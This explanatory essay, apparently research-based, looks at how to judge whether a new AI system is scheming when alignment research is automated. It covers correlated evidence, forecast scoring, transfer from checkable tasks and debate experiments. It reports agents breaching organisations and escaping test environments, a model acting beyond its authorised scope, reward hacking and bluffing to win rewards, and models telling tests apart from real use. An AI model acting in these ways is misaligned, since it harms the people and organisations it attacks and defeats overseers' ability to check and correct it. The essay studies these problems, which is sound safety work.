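OpenAI learned that its GPT-4o update was a mistake after releasing it, and could withdraw it within days. Releasing a far more capable system would also show whether it is safe, because people would see what it does with real access to money, computers and laboratories. But if it isn't safe, the harm may be irreversible. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence when deciding whether to release it.

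### What goes into a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues call the outcome of this work an overall safety assessment. They define it as an estimate of the probability that a new system is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective:

P(the new system is not scheming | evidence).

A developer's confidence that a new system is not scheming needs to be calibrated as well as high. If the developer is 99 percent confident about each of many systems, about one in a hundred should turn out to be scheming. The assessment may be a long technical report or one person's judgment after reading the evidence.

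Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research behind each safety assessment. Each generation of agents helps people assess the next. If the result is good enough, the company deploys the new generation and uses it to help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the first generation isn't scheming. They argue that the plan could still leave a company confident in a dangerous system, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

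Bowkis and colleagues start their argument by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, as when proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Reasonable experts may disagree on a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

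They expect such tasks to arise throughout a safety assessment. Researchers can't safely give a system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests, model organisms and signals in the system's internal activity. Somebody has to judge how much each result reveals about behaviour nobody has observed, and combine the results into one probability, although the same mistake may affect several of them.

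Scientists have often made mistakes of this kind and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Being wrong about light for decades did little harm, but a mistake in alignment could go undiscovered until it causes a disaster.

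Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because developers train agents to win reviewers' approval. Agents might also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one agent may repeat the same mistake across many papers, and reviewers may have to read those papers in a hurry. Some arguments may use concepts that people can't understand. And if agents start designing the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that optimises for it.

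These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues cite failures of current models that people caught, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks, and agree that many are still fairly easy to catch. The examples show that agents make serious errors on hard tasks, but they can't show how many errors reviewers miss.

### Direct feedback and safe feedback

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team calls tasks like these "unsafe to verify". Giving a drug to patients is the most direct way to find out whether it works, but some may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may respond differently from a patient.

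The note compares three ways to train an AI system to make money: trading with a virtual wallet, trading with a real one, and trying to raise a company's value by any legal means. Each option gives more direct feedback than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk. Even with the third, an irresponsible company could try several times and learn from the results, but nobody could learn this way by repeatedly deploying a misaligned superintelligence.

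The comparison covers only the danger of getting feedback. A system that safely learned to make money could still be misaligned. The difference in how dangerous it is to get feedback could let companies automate research on making AI more capable sooner than research on making it safe, even if both need equally difficult thinking.

Developers can get closer to direct feedback by giving a new system access to a few accounts before many, or by letting it act only with a person's approval. Problems that show up at that stage are real, and the harm is usually limited. However, good behaviour when a system has little opportunity to do harm is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it has more, especially if it can tell which situation it is in. According to the note, much depends on how far lessons from today's models will apply to superhuman ones, which is disputed.

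### Ten favourable studies and one shared assumption

Combining sound studies can still lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. An error in that theory could weaken all ten, though they don't quantify the effect.

Suppose that, before any research, a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Suppose also that a safe system does well in every study, while an unsafe one does well half the time. Each good result then doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the studies err independently, ten good results raise those odds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1 percent chance that the system is unsafe.

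Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption, which is 80 percent likely to be true. If it is false, every system does well and the studies reveal nothing. Out of 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe systems, the numbers that do well in all ten studies are:

| | Safe systems | Unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption true | 800 of 800 | about 1 of 800 |
| Assumption false | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
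| Total | 1,000 | about 201 |

About 201 of the 1,201 systems with ten good results, or 17 percent, are unsafe. Ten more studies that rely on the same assumption would hardly change this share, but one equally strong study that relied on a different assumption would reduce it to about 9 percent. Testing the assumption would help more if it raised the probability that the assumption is true from 80 to 95 percent, because the chance that a system is unsafe would then fall to about 5 percent.

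The figure of 17 percent also depends on what happens when the assumption fails. If every system then did well or badly at random, ten good results in a row would be strong evidence that the assumption was true, and the chance that the system is unsafe would again be about 0.1 percent. An assumption is dangerous when its failure produces good results. For example, researchers may assume that a model can't distinguish a test from ordinary use. If it can, an unsafe model could behave well in all ten studies.

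In practice, the assessor has to work out which assumptions the studies share. Studies can depend on one another because the same agents wrote them, the same people reviewed them or they used the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. They point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that engineers have proposed for recording how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These are useful for dependencies that somebody has already noticed.

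They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. Its accuracy would provide a score, and people would have much less to read. But if all the originals contained the same mistake, even the best possible summary would reproduce it.

### Reasons to trust human evaluation

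The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic about how much of this research people can evaluate. He distinguishes three kinds of work. The first aims to improve a measurement, such as a model's error rate. In the second, normal science, researchers test ideas with experiments or check them with mathematics. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, which can't be tested in these ways when people need to evaluate it, so they can only think and argue about it.

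Carlsmith considers much of alignment research to be normal science. Researchers train a model in some unusual way, predict what it will do and look at the result. They have advantages over biologists because they can copy a model, inspect every part of it and run experiments at computer speed. People have a good record of judging work in biology and physics, and companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate research done by AI in those fields. He therefore hopes to automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work.

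Carlsmith counts a safety assessment as partly conceptual, because somebody has to turn many different results into an estimate of risk. He also thinks people have a weak record of evaluating conceptual research. So he mostly agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about the final judgment, and they disagree more about how far experiments can reduce what that judgment has to cover.

Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a good story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. For the same reason, a convincing safety report from a very capable AI system deserves less trust than an identical report from a person whose abilities and motives we know, unless we have other evidence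 about how the system produced it.

A more general reason for optimism is that judging work is often easier than doing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an early talk on the subject, the alignment researcher Jan Leike notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they couldn't build. He believes the same is true of academic research, including alignment research. If an AI assistant points to a bug and gives an input that triggers it, a programmer can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it.

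Leike also describes a way to test whether such assistance works. Researchers make a second version of an answer with a deliberate flaw. They show each person one version at random, with or without an assistant, and record whether the person finds the flaw. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can score the result without relying on anyone's opinion of the text. In a related experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read model-written critiques. A listener objected that an assistant might recognise signs of editing rather than the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out.

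He acknowledged that cryptography has exceptions to the rule, and that it is hard to know when to trust an assistant on work that people can't check directly. Another problem is that a critic may find no flaws in a safety assessment either because it is sound or because the critic missed something. People can often confirm a faulty experiment once a critic identifies it, but a company about to deploy a system also needs to know whether any flaws remain.

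One argument is that if progress is gradual, each assessment has to cover only a small change. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan based on the hope that one generation of agents can solve the problems posed by the next if the gap between them stays small. A reader of the AI Security Institute note adds that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, and that more frequent releases have made the gaps smaller.

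Small steps between models help because methods that worked on the last model are more likely to work on the next. But they also require more safety assessments, and if each has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, ten in a row have only about a 60 percent chance of all being right. A small increase in ability can also matter a great deal if it lets a model recognise tests for the first time. The case for small steps is strongest if developers discover their mistakes about one model before they deploy the next.

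### Scoring forecasts and learning from incidents

One way to discover mistakes is to include forecasts in an assessment that somebody can later check. For example, an assessor could give a probability that the developer will disclose, within six months of release, that the system entered a computer network without permission. A common score for such forecasts is

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.98 and one of 20 percent scores 0.64. If it doesn't, they score 0.0001 and 0.04.

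Someone who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. Stating a more reassuring number than they believe would therefore worsen their expected score. The outcome is a recorded fact, although people have to define the event, and a company might not notice or disclose it.

Carlsmith proposes testing AI forecasters on events that happened after their training data ended, or on simulated societies that researchers can run forward to see the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can predict sets of correlated events, since an assessor needs the same skill to combine related studies. A good record on such questions would be some reason to trust an assessor's method.

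A track record would reveal much less about the chance of a rare disaster than about minor incidents. Suppose one assessor puts the risk of disaster at 0.1 percent per release and another puts it at 1 percent. The chance of a hundred releases without a disaster is 90 percent if the first is right and 37 percent if the second is, so a clean record would favour the first assessor by only about 2.5 to 1. It is easier to show that a person or system predicts minor incidents well, but they may still misjudge a disaster with different causes.

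Incidents can also count against an assessment that included no explicit forecast, and several came to light between July and September 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that its systems had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted about 700 participants among some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

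On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

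By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

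The attack and the breaches happened during evaluations, so they are mainly evidence against the belief that the test environments would contain the models. That evidence is strong, because whether an outside organisation was breached doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. But it came late. Anthropic's disclosure came at least about three months after the first of the evaluations involved, and Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Three months is soon enough to fix a faulty test environment, but it would be too late if the first failure were irreversible.

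The number of incidents doesn't show how often models behave this way, because nobody has published the total number of comparable runs and companies can report only the cases they notice. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is more encouraging because the problem appeared in tests before the public release.

### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

If evidence about a system's behaviour comes too late, developers might train agents on tasks with reliable checks and hope that the agents also become good at judging safety. Yin, Fu and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests of this kind of transfer in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 5,000 requests, using the same algorithm but different requests and rewards. A program can check answers on the MATH500 benchmark, while a model judges responses to the open-ended requests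 in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a rule | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, checked against known answers | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training only on mathematics produced 45 percent of the AlpacaEval gain from training directly on open-ended requests, and 71 percent of the Arena-Hard gain. So some ability carried over, although a round of training on checkable answers had left DeepSeek's Arena-Hard score slightly lower. More checkable data didn't close the gap. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on open-ended requests also improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics did.

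These open-ended scores reflect a model judge's preferences, some of which the reward model may share, although Yin and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted Arena-Hard for length and formatting. A more basic limitation is that people can usually recognise a helpful chat response, so success on chat is weak evidence about tasks where people's judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues make the same objection to optimism based on models' writing, which is a fuzzy task but fairly easy to supervise.

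Bad behavior can carry over too. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more broadly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved dishonestly and harmfully in unrelated settings. What a model carries over from checkable tasks therefore depends on what its training rewards, including any cheating that goes undetected.

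A check can also reward bluffing even when its own code has no bugs. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a model that has to decide whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. No set of tests can confirm "correct" in the same way. If the tests miss a bug, a model that answers "correct" gets the reward whether or not it looked for bugs.

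Let b be the reward for this bluff, r the reward for a valid counterexample and p the chance that the model finds one when it tries. Trying has an expected reward of p·r, so it pays better than bluffing only if

p·r / b > 1.

If the two rewards are equal, bluffing has the higher expected reward whenever the model's search can fail. If the reward for a counterexample is four times as large, searching has the higher expected reward once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The "race" is between the model's improving ability to find bugs and training that teaches it to stop looking. A safety reviewer trained in this way could learn to approve anything its tests can't show to be flawed, although developers can reduce the risk by increasing the reward for confirmed flaws.

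Bowkis and colleagues see a deeper problem in choosing the training task. Suppose developers want agents to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, so they train the agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agents may learn a lot about models' behaviour, but if those tests don't measure honesty well, they may not get better at designing experiments. To find out, developers would need a way to judge the agents' experiments, which they lacked from the start.

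One partial answer, suggested by Carlsmith, is to train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still evaluate, and use the results to predict its performance on problems they can't evaluate. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments did something similar across subjects, and their methods carried over better to mathematics than to coding. Such tests become less informative if the model can tell when people can no longer check its work.

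Some theory also addresses how many proxies are enough. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard learning-theory framework for working out how many examples a learner needs to do well on new ones. Here, the learner sees some proxies from a family and has to do well on the rest. Each proxy has its own situations, scoring rule and acceptable level of error.

Random testing of a finished system offers a simpler guarantee of this kind. If the system would fail at least 5 percent of a family of tests, its chance of passing 60 chosen at random is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. Passing all 60 is good evidence that it would fail fewer than 5 percent of the whole family. The result gives no information about situations outside the family, and nobody knows how to draw a random sample of all the situations in which a powerful system could cause harm. The guarantees in *Alignment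 via Generalization* similarly depend on how well the chosen proxies represent the real aim.

### Whether debate can make the question checkable

Developers could try to break a hard question into parts that people can judge, instead of training on easier questions. In debate, a proposal from 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Each debater tries to expose the other's weakest claim, so the judge may need to examine only a small part of the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the transcript they must inspect, and proves that this number can be very small even for complex questions.

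A dishonest debater can still defeat the method by producing a long argument with a flaw that the opponent can't find in a reasonable time. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for claims that don't depend too heavily on any single part. Suppose Alice, one of the AI systems, claims that a statistical method is sound because most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. She says that two thirds of the papers do. If her overall claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob, her opponent, picks one of her supposed supporting papers at random. His chance of finding a false one is at least

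(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

After 16 independent tries, the chance that Bob has missed every false one is about 1 percent. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive to a single mistake, and she then loses.

The savings grow when each paper's claim must also be split up. With three such levels and 99 claims at each split, a complete check would cover 970,299 claims. If Bob has a 1/4 chance at every level, he has a 1/64 chance of reaching a false claim in each run, so 293 runs give him a 99 percent chance of catching Alice. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgments only as answers to questions. However, they also take those answers as given, so if people share a mistake about the final, simple question,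 an honest debater cannot correct it.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In ordinary training, the judge read only the solution. In debate training, it also read a critique, and the model being trained learned to write both. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but withheld them from both kinds of training.

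In ordinary training, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

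The gain depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The limit kept the game balanced but could also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in some way.

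In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without further training on programming and logic problems. Debate made the judge's verdicts more accurate in three of five pairs of models. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues say it is untested on tasks that no program can check.

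The largest human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 members of the public as judges for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading an exchange between AI systems.

| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
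|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people correct their beliefs, while one-sided advice did not. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance. People's final accuracy was still low, since guessing would give 50 percent. The percentages also suggest that only about 92 people took part in that comparison. Some judges also discussed their answers in groups. In groups with only one kind of judge, members of a correct minority gave up their answers more often than members of an incorrect minority adopted the right one. Carro and colleagues found the opposite in diverse groups, which is a reason to choose judges with different backgrounds.

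All these experiments used questions with known answers. A safety assessment would also include questions such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a new system, and experts may still disagree about that after hearing both sides. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting up the assessment could still help if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but it is not yet known whether they do.

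Li and colleagues assume that if every part has the right answer, an agreed rule for combining the parts gives the right answer to the whole, and that people can easily verify this. In the example of the ten studies, correct answers about each study can still combine into a wrong answer. Bob could check each study and find it accurately reported. To win, he would have to notice the shared assumption and argue that the studies shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. If somebody had tested the assumption, the judge could look at the result. Otherwise, the judge would have to decide how likely the assumption is to be true.
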